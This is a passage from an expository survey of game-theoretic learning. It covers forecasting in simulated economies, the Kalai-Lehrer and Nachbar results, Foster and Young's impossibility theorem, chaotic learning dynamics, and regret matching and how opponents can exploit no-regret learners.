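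In a related model, Naimzada and Pireddu (2020) found that adding accurate forecasters made the steady price stable under a wider range of conditions, but also made chaotic price movements possible.

### Other simulated economies

One can object that Dosi and colleagues' conclusion rests on the feedbacks in one model, and that least squares is far from the best possible forecaster. They accept that other models need testing and that better nonlinear methods might exist. But they also argue, without testing it, that even someone who knew all the equations of their economy generally could not predict a firm's demand better than a heuristic does, because innovation keeps changing the conditions.

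In a different simulated economy, more sophisticated forecasting did work. In *Forecasting in a complex environment* (Catullo, Gallegati and Russo, 2022), firms predicted their sales growth with a naive rule, a regression on past growth, or a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies its forecasting formulas and keeps the most successful. All firms in a run used the same method. Forecasts from the regression and the genetic algorithm were right on average and reasonably accurate, and firms that used them made higher profits. After a change in government policy or bank regulation, these forecasts remained right on average unless the change was very large. The firms had a somewhat easier task, though, since they were mainly predicting which way their sales were heading.

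Yet the economy as a whole still grew more slowly. Firms with better forecasts expanded and the market became less competitive, so a larger share of national income went to profits and a smaller share to wages. This slowed growth, which depends heavily on workers' spending in this economy. Catullo and colleagues note that good forecasting harmed the economy in their model, whereas bad forecasting harmed it in the model by Dosi and colleagues.

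In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) replaced some firms that followed fixed rules with programs that learned by trial and error how to maximize profit. Total output rose with the number of learners, although some of their strategies made the economy less stable. The programs learned which decisions paid, so they could do well without predicting demand accurately. Delli Gatti, Coletta and colleagues also replaced a fraction of the firms with learners in *Emergent Strategic Behaviour in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model with Reinforcement Learning*. In one version, the learners pooled their experience into a single estimate of what each decision was worth, so a firm could learn from other firms' mistakes as well as its own.

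## What can be proved about predicting opponents who are also learning

In the simulated economies, every firm tried to predict a market of other firms that were also changing. A simulation can show that one forecasting rule fails in such conditions, but a better rule might have worked. Theorems about repeated games cover every forecasting method that meets certain conditions. Some show how two players can learn to predict each other, while others show that no method works for both players in slightly altered versions of matching pennies.

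### When players learn to predict each other

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the strongest positive result. In its model, players repeat a game forever. Each player knows her own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the strategies the others may be using, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to them. A strategy here is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history, so an opponent's strategy includes how she learns.

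The theorem requires the players' beliefs to be compatible with the strategies the players use. The simplest way to meet this condition is for each player to give the opponent's true strategy some probability, however small, which is known as a grain of truth. The players' forecasts then become accurate in the long run, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

In repeated matching pennies, one player wins a round if the coins match, and her opponent wins if they differ. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to follow each of three plans: always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin every round. In fact, he always shows heads.

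| Heads seen in a row | Her probability that he always shows heads | Her forecast of heads next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 89% | 94% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

The same thing happens with much longer lists of plans. Suppose he follows a plan without any randomness, and she gave it a probability of 1% at the start. Whenever she thought his actual move had a chance of half or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability she gives the true plan. That probability never falls and can't exceed 100%, so she can be this wrong at most six times. The proof for random plans is harder, but it also relies on a limit to how often she can be surprised. Once both players forecast well, each is best-responding to roughly what the other will do, which is what an equilibrium requires.

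The theorem covers only forecasts of what will actually happen. A player can still be wrong about how her opponent would respond to moves she never makes, as Downing's revised program was about TESTER in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

### Why open-minded players may still fail

No forecasting method can predict every opponent. For any method, there is an opponent who shows tails whenever the method gives heads a chance of more than half, and heads otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points in every round. A player's beliefs therefore have to leave out some strategies, and the opponent's may be one of them. Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that leaving out the opponent's strategy is hard to avoid in many games.

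Nachbar uses the same three plans as an example. If each player expects the other to follow one of them and best-responds, neither will follow any of the three, because each does better by reacting to the other's first move. If both show heads in round 1, she concludes that he probably always shows heads, so she shows heads again. He draws the same conclusion about her and switches to tails.

He is right, and he wins round 2. She has now seen both heads and tails from him, which rules out the two constant plans and leaves only the fair coin. Against a fair coin, her choice makes no difference, so she may as well keep showing heads. He keeps showing tails, and she loses every round while believing he is random. No run of tails, however long, will change her mind, because her list didn't include a plan that starts with heads and then switches to tails for good.

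A longer list doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar's theorem is about two players who each have a set of plans that they regard as normal, such as all plans that remember at most the last ten rounds. The set has to be neutral, which mainly means the following:

- It doesn't depend on the payoffs, and it treats the two players and their actions alike.
- If it contains a plan, it also contains trivial variations, such as the same plan with heads and tails swapped.
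- If it contains a plan that randomises, it also contains a plan that always picks one of the moves the random plan might have made.

Suppose neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. Then no beliefs let both players learn every plan in the set and also find a best response inside it. The theorem applies to players who care little enough about the future, but in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors it holds however patient they are.

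The proof is short for matching pennies. Suppose she uses a plan without randomness. If he follows the same plan with heads and tails swapped, he beats her in every round. His plan is also in the set, so she must be able to learn to predict it. But if she could foresee losing every round, she would change her plan, so her original plan was not a best response. Random plans don't help, because if a random plan is a best response, so is every non-random plan that uses only moves the random plan might make. Her best response is therefore always outside the set. Adding more complicated plans to the set makes the best response more complicated too.

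Nachbar's theorem shows that being open-minded does not guarantee successful learning, and that players may need to start with compatible beliefs. Nachbar does not claim that learning will fail, or that it is likely to. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) later generalised the result. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every plan in the set. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

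### Rational players with private tastes

In ordinary matching pennies, two players who know the payoffs can work out that each should toss a fair coin. If both do, each predicts the other's probabilities perfectly. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, ruled out this solution by making the payoffs private. In their example, the loser buys the winner a treat, which might be an ice cream cone if both coins show heads or a milk shake if both show tails. Each player knows only their own tastes.

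Suppose a match on heads is worth 1.02 to her, a match on tails is worth 1, and any mismatch costs her 1. If she thinks he will show heads with probability p, her expected payoffs are

heads: 2.02p − 1

tails: 1 − 2p

The expected payoffs are equal only if p is exactly 2/4.02, or about 0.4975. A strictly rational player randomises only when she is indifferent, so she will toss a coin only if she forecasts exactly this value.

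Her forecast depends on her initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten rounds of matching pennies have about a million possible histories, so she has at most about a million possible forecasts for round 11. But her tastes could have been any number in some range, so the chance that one of those forecasts makes her exactly indifferent is zero. She therefore always strictly prefers one side of the coin, and so does he.

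Suppose both forecast well. If she is certain to show heads, he foresees this and shows tails. But then she would have foreseen his tails and shown tails herself. Every other pair of moves leads to the same contradiction, so at least one player must forecast badly in every round.

This version of the argument assumes that players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who also care about future rounds, as long as they value later rounds at least slightly less than earlier ones. They start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions, then change each payoff slightly at random before play begins. The players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves, but may have any beliefs and use any learning rule. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error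 of their forecast probabilities shrinks to zero. For almost all payoffs, at least one player is certain never to learn to predict the other, and play is certain never to settle near an equilibrium.

In a nearly zero-sum game, two good forecasters can't both expect to gain much, even if they are patient enough to follow predictable patterns of rewards and punishments. If either became predictable for even one round, the other could exploit it. So both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires a coincidence with probability zero. In these games, Kalai and Lehrer's condition therefore fails for at least one player, whatever the players believe at the start.

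When both players use fictitious play in ordinary matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium without either player randomizing. An observer could predict those frequencies well even though the players can't predict each other's next move.

The theorem also depends on players being perfectly rational. A player who accepts a nearly best response can randomise whenever two actions are almost equally good. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies such players, who form a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, test it against recent moves, and adopt a new one if it fails.

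### Learning that never settles

Real players are less than perfectly rational, and they often play games with many more actions. Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked what happens when two simple learners meet in such a game. They generated games at random with 50 actions for each player. After each step, a player updates a score for every action:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + the action's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy

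The player then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). The parameter α sets how fast she forgets, and β sets how strongly she favours actions with high scores. The third important parameter is the correlation between the players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game. Economists have found that rules of this kind describe reasonably well how people learn simple games.

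The outcome depends mainly on this correlation and on the ratio α/β. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, describe the general pattern:

| Interests | Short memory (high α/β) | Long memory (low α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | strategies settle at one point | mostly chaos |
| Aligned | strategies settle at one point | strategies settle at one of many points |

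In the chaotic region, the players' strategies keep changing without ever repeating. But in two-player games that are exactly zero-sum, the strategies settle if the players forget at all. The behaviour is most complicated when the players' interests are opposed but not completely, at a correlation of about −0.6, and the players forget almost nothing. Galla and Farmer say they do not understand why.

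Sanders and colleagues give examples from three-player games with 20 actions each and partly opposed interests. The middle column shows how much a payoff from 50 steps ago counts compared with a new one.

| Memory loss α | Weight of a payoff from 50 steps ago | What the strategies did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | settled |
| 0.038 | 14% | repeated a long cycle |
| 0.037 | 15% | low-dimensional chaos |
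| 0.01 | 61% | high-dimensional chaos |

A long memory helps a player predict an opponent with fixed habits, because it provides more data. When the opponents are also learning, long memories can keep everyone's play from settling. But players can settle without playing well. Forgetful players settle partly because they respond only weakly to differences in payoff. Once play under this learning rule settles, each action's probability is proportional to e^(β/α × payoff). If β/α is 2, an action that earns 0.5 less than the best one is still played 37% as often as the best one.

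Dimension determines how much data a forecaster needs. One way to predict a complicated process is to find a past moment that closely resembles the present and assume that the same thing will happen next. If a close match must be within a tenth of the possible range in every independent direction, the forecaster needs about 1,000 observations for a process with three dimensions and about 10²⁰ for one with twenty. Someone who knew the payoffs and both learning rules could compute the next step directly, but players usually have only the record of past play.

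In a 2011 draft, Galla and Farmer conjectured that some games are unlearnable by any method. In the published version, they claim only that behaviour is inherently unpredictable "at least for some learning algorithms". In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) provide evidence that the problem is not limited to one rule. They looked for best-reply cycles, in which players who take turns switching to their best response end up repeating the same sequence of moves. These cycles predicted when six well-known learning rules would fail to settle, and they were dominant in complicated, competitive games. This fits Spiliopoulos and Hertwig's finding that large games with conflicting interests rarely have a pure equilibrium, since without one, players who keep switching to their best response never settle.

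Strategies settle less readily when there are more players. Sanders and colleagues calculate that, when players' payoffs are unrelated, the value of α/β needed for strategies to settle, adjusted for the size of the game, grows with the square root of the number of opponents. It is twice as high with five players as with two, and three times as high with ten. With three or more players, even zero-sum games can be chaotic when players forget a little.

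People's choices can cycle too. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups play a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups kept cycling, although some economists had argued that such reasoning would help players reach an equilibrium. Players reasoned about two steps ahead, and gained about half a step with each session.

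A group's average behavior may be predictable even when its members' behavior is not. In the El Farol bar problem, which resembles the market-entry game, people want to go to a bar only if less than, say, 60% of the population goes. If they all expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is crowded. According to *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, simulations of people with varied and changing forecasts consistently produce an average attendance of 60%. Attendance can still vary a little or a lot from one evening to the next.

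### Regret matching

A player can also respond to her results without forecasting anything. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed a rule called regret matching, which needs only the player's own payoffs and the history of play. Suppose her last action was j. For every other action k, she looks back at all the rounds in which she played j and works out how much more she would have earned with k:

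regret = total extra payoff from k in those rounds / number of rounds played so far

She then switches to k with a probability equal to this regret divided by a constant μ, or never if the regret is negative. If she doesn't switch, she plays j again. μ has to be large enough that she always has some chance of staying with j. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a μ of 5 is enough.

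Here are three rounds worked by hand, with her moves in rounds 2 and 3 drawn from the probabilities in the row above:

| Round | Her move | His move | Her payoff | Regret about her last move | Probabilities for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | −1 | paper 1, scissors 2 | rock 40%, paper 20%, scissors 40% |
| 2 | scissors | rock | −1 | rock 0.5, paper 1 | rock 10%, paper 20%, scissors 70% |
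| 3 | scissors | paper | 1 | rock −0.33, paper 0.33 | rock 0%, paper 7%, scissors 93% |

She lost round 1, when scissors would have earned her 2 more and paper 1 more. Dividing these differences by 5 gives a 40% chance of switching to scissors and a 20% chance of switching to paper. After round 3, she considers both rounds in which she played scissors. Paper would have earned 2 more in round 2 and 1 less in round 3, for a total of 1, or an average of 0.33 over the three rounds. She almost certainly plays scissors again, although she has made no prediction about his next move.

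If every player uses this rule, the long-run frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal, like a driver at a traffic light, and no player gains by disobeying it as long as the others obey theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria require the players' choices to be linked. In a repeated game, the history that all the players see can take the place of the traffic light. Hart and Mas-Colell do not prove that play will reach a Nash equilibrium or that the frequencies will settle at one point in the set.

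This result requires everyone to follow the rule, but Hart and Mas-Colell also give a variant that protects a single player whatever the others do. She chooses her probabilities so that, for each action, the regrets that favour switching away from it balance those that favour switching to it. After the first two rounds above, for example, she would play paper with certainty, since she regrets both rock and scissors and has no regrets yet about paper. An opponent could foresee that move and beat it, but over time all her average regrets shrink to zero.

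Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* adapts regret matching to players who see only their own past payoffs. These players don't need to know the rules of the game or how many other players there are. If all players use this version, their long-run play again approaches correlated equilibrium.

### What having no regrets is worth

When a player's regrets vanish, her average payoff is at least what the best single action would have earned against her opponent's moves. So in a fair zero-sum game she at least breaks even in the long run, as an equilibrium player does. But she can also profit from an opponent's bias. Against the rock-paper-scissors opponent who favours rock, she eventually earns at least as much as a player who always chooses paper. Even if he changes his habits on purpose, she can't lose on average in the long run.

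The no-regret guarantee is limited because it compares a player's earnings only with what she would have earned by never changing her action. Any single action breaks even against an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors, so a player could have no regret and still earn nothing from the opponent's predictable play.

Regret also ignores how an opponent would have responded. In the prisoner's dilemma, whenever a player cooperates, defecting would have earned her at least 1 point more if the other player's move had stayed the same, so her regret can vanish only if she almost stops cooperating. Against tit for tat, she then has almost no regret but earns about 1 point a round, when always cooperating would have earned her 3.

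### Exploiting a learner who has no regrets

People beat simple computer rules in the duopoly experiment by teaching them to give way, and the same can happen to learners with a no-regret guarantee. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study a player who knows that her opponent uses a no-regret rule. She can always earn at least about as much per round as a Stackelberg leader, who commits to a strategy in advance and lets the other player best-respond. To do so, she keeps playing the leader's strategy, adjusted slightly so that he has a single best response. Any other action gives him a lower payoff, so he can't keep choosing it without building up regret. The proof assumes that none of his actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of his other actions is always at least as good.

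In some games, she can do better than a leader. Many popular no-regret rules, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based, meaning that they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another's. She can exploit such a rule in the following game, where she chooses the row and he, the learner, chooses the column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | hers 0, his 1 | hers −10, his −10 | hers −10, his 0 |
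| Down | hers 0, his −10 | hers −10, his 10 | hers 10, his 0 |

A leader can't earn more than 0 here. She gains only when she plays Down more than half the time and the follower plays Right, but if she committed to playing Down that often, he would prefer Middle.

Suppose instead that she plays Up for 100 rounds and then Down for 100. During the first half, he learns to play Left. By round 100, Left would have earned him a total of 100, Right 0 and Middle −1,000. When she switches to Down, Left's total falls by 10 each round and reaches 0 after ten rounds. Right then has the highest total until Middle catches up at the end. He therefore plays Right for about 90 rounds, and she earns 10 in each of them. Her average over the whole match is about 4.5 a round, and it would be the same in a longer match if she still switched halfway.

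He has no regret in the usual sense, because his total is about 0 and no single action would have earned more than 0 if he had played it in all 200 rounds. But in the rounds when he played Right, Middle would have earned him about 900. Game theorists capture this with swap regret, which measures how much a player could have gained by replacing each action with the best alternative for the rounds in which he used it.

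Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret vanishes, his opponent can't earn more in the long run than a Stackelberg leader would. Each action he uses regularly is then close to a best response to what she played in the rounds when he used it, so she is in the same position as a leader in each of those groups of rounds. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the game is constant-sum, as zero-sum games are, or if the learner has only two actions, because with two actions low ordinary regret implies low swap regret.

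Hart and Mas-Colell's one-player variant is safe in this sense because its regret for every replacement goes to zero. A method that Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published in 2005 converts other no-regret rules into safe ones. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that safety requires low swap regret. For any learning rule without it, some game lets an opponent earn substantially more than a leader, although that game may give the opponent a very large number of actions.

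Even a safe rule can take a long time to protect its user. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a leader should earn 0 but can earn r/ε a round, where r is the learner's remaining average regret and ε is a small number. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learner's regret after T rounds is 1/√T. After 10,000 rounds, the leader can still gain 1 point a round, and this falls to 0.1 only after a million rounds.

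The same work also cites a 2025 result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who found that learners need a stronger guarantee than low swap regret in games where players have private information or move in sequence. Auctions and bargaining often have these features. Two-player poker has them too, but it is zero-sum, so ordinary no-regret rules already protect a learner.

An opponent may have less power over several learners than over one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the opponent earns strictly less than a leader would. A leader's payoff is defined by having the other players respond with a Nash equilibrium, but two learners can settle into a correlated equilibrium that is worse for the opponent. She can still guarantee herself what a leader would earn if the learners responded with a correlated equilibrium.
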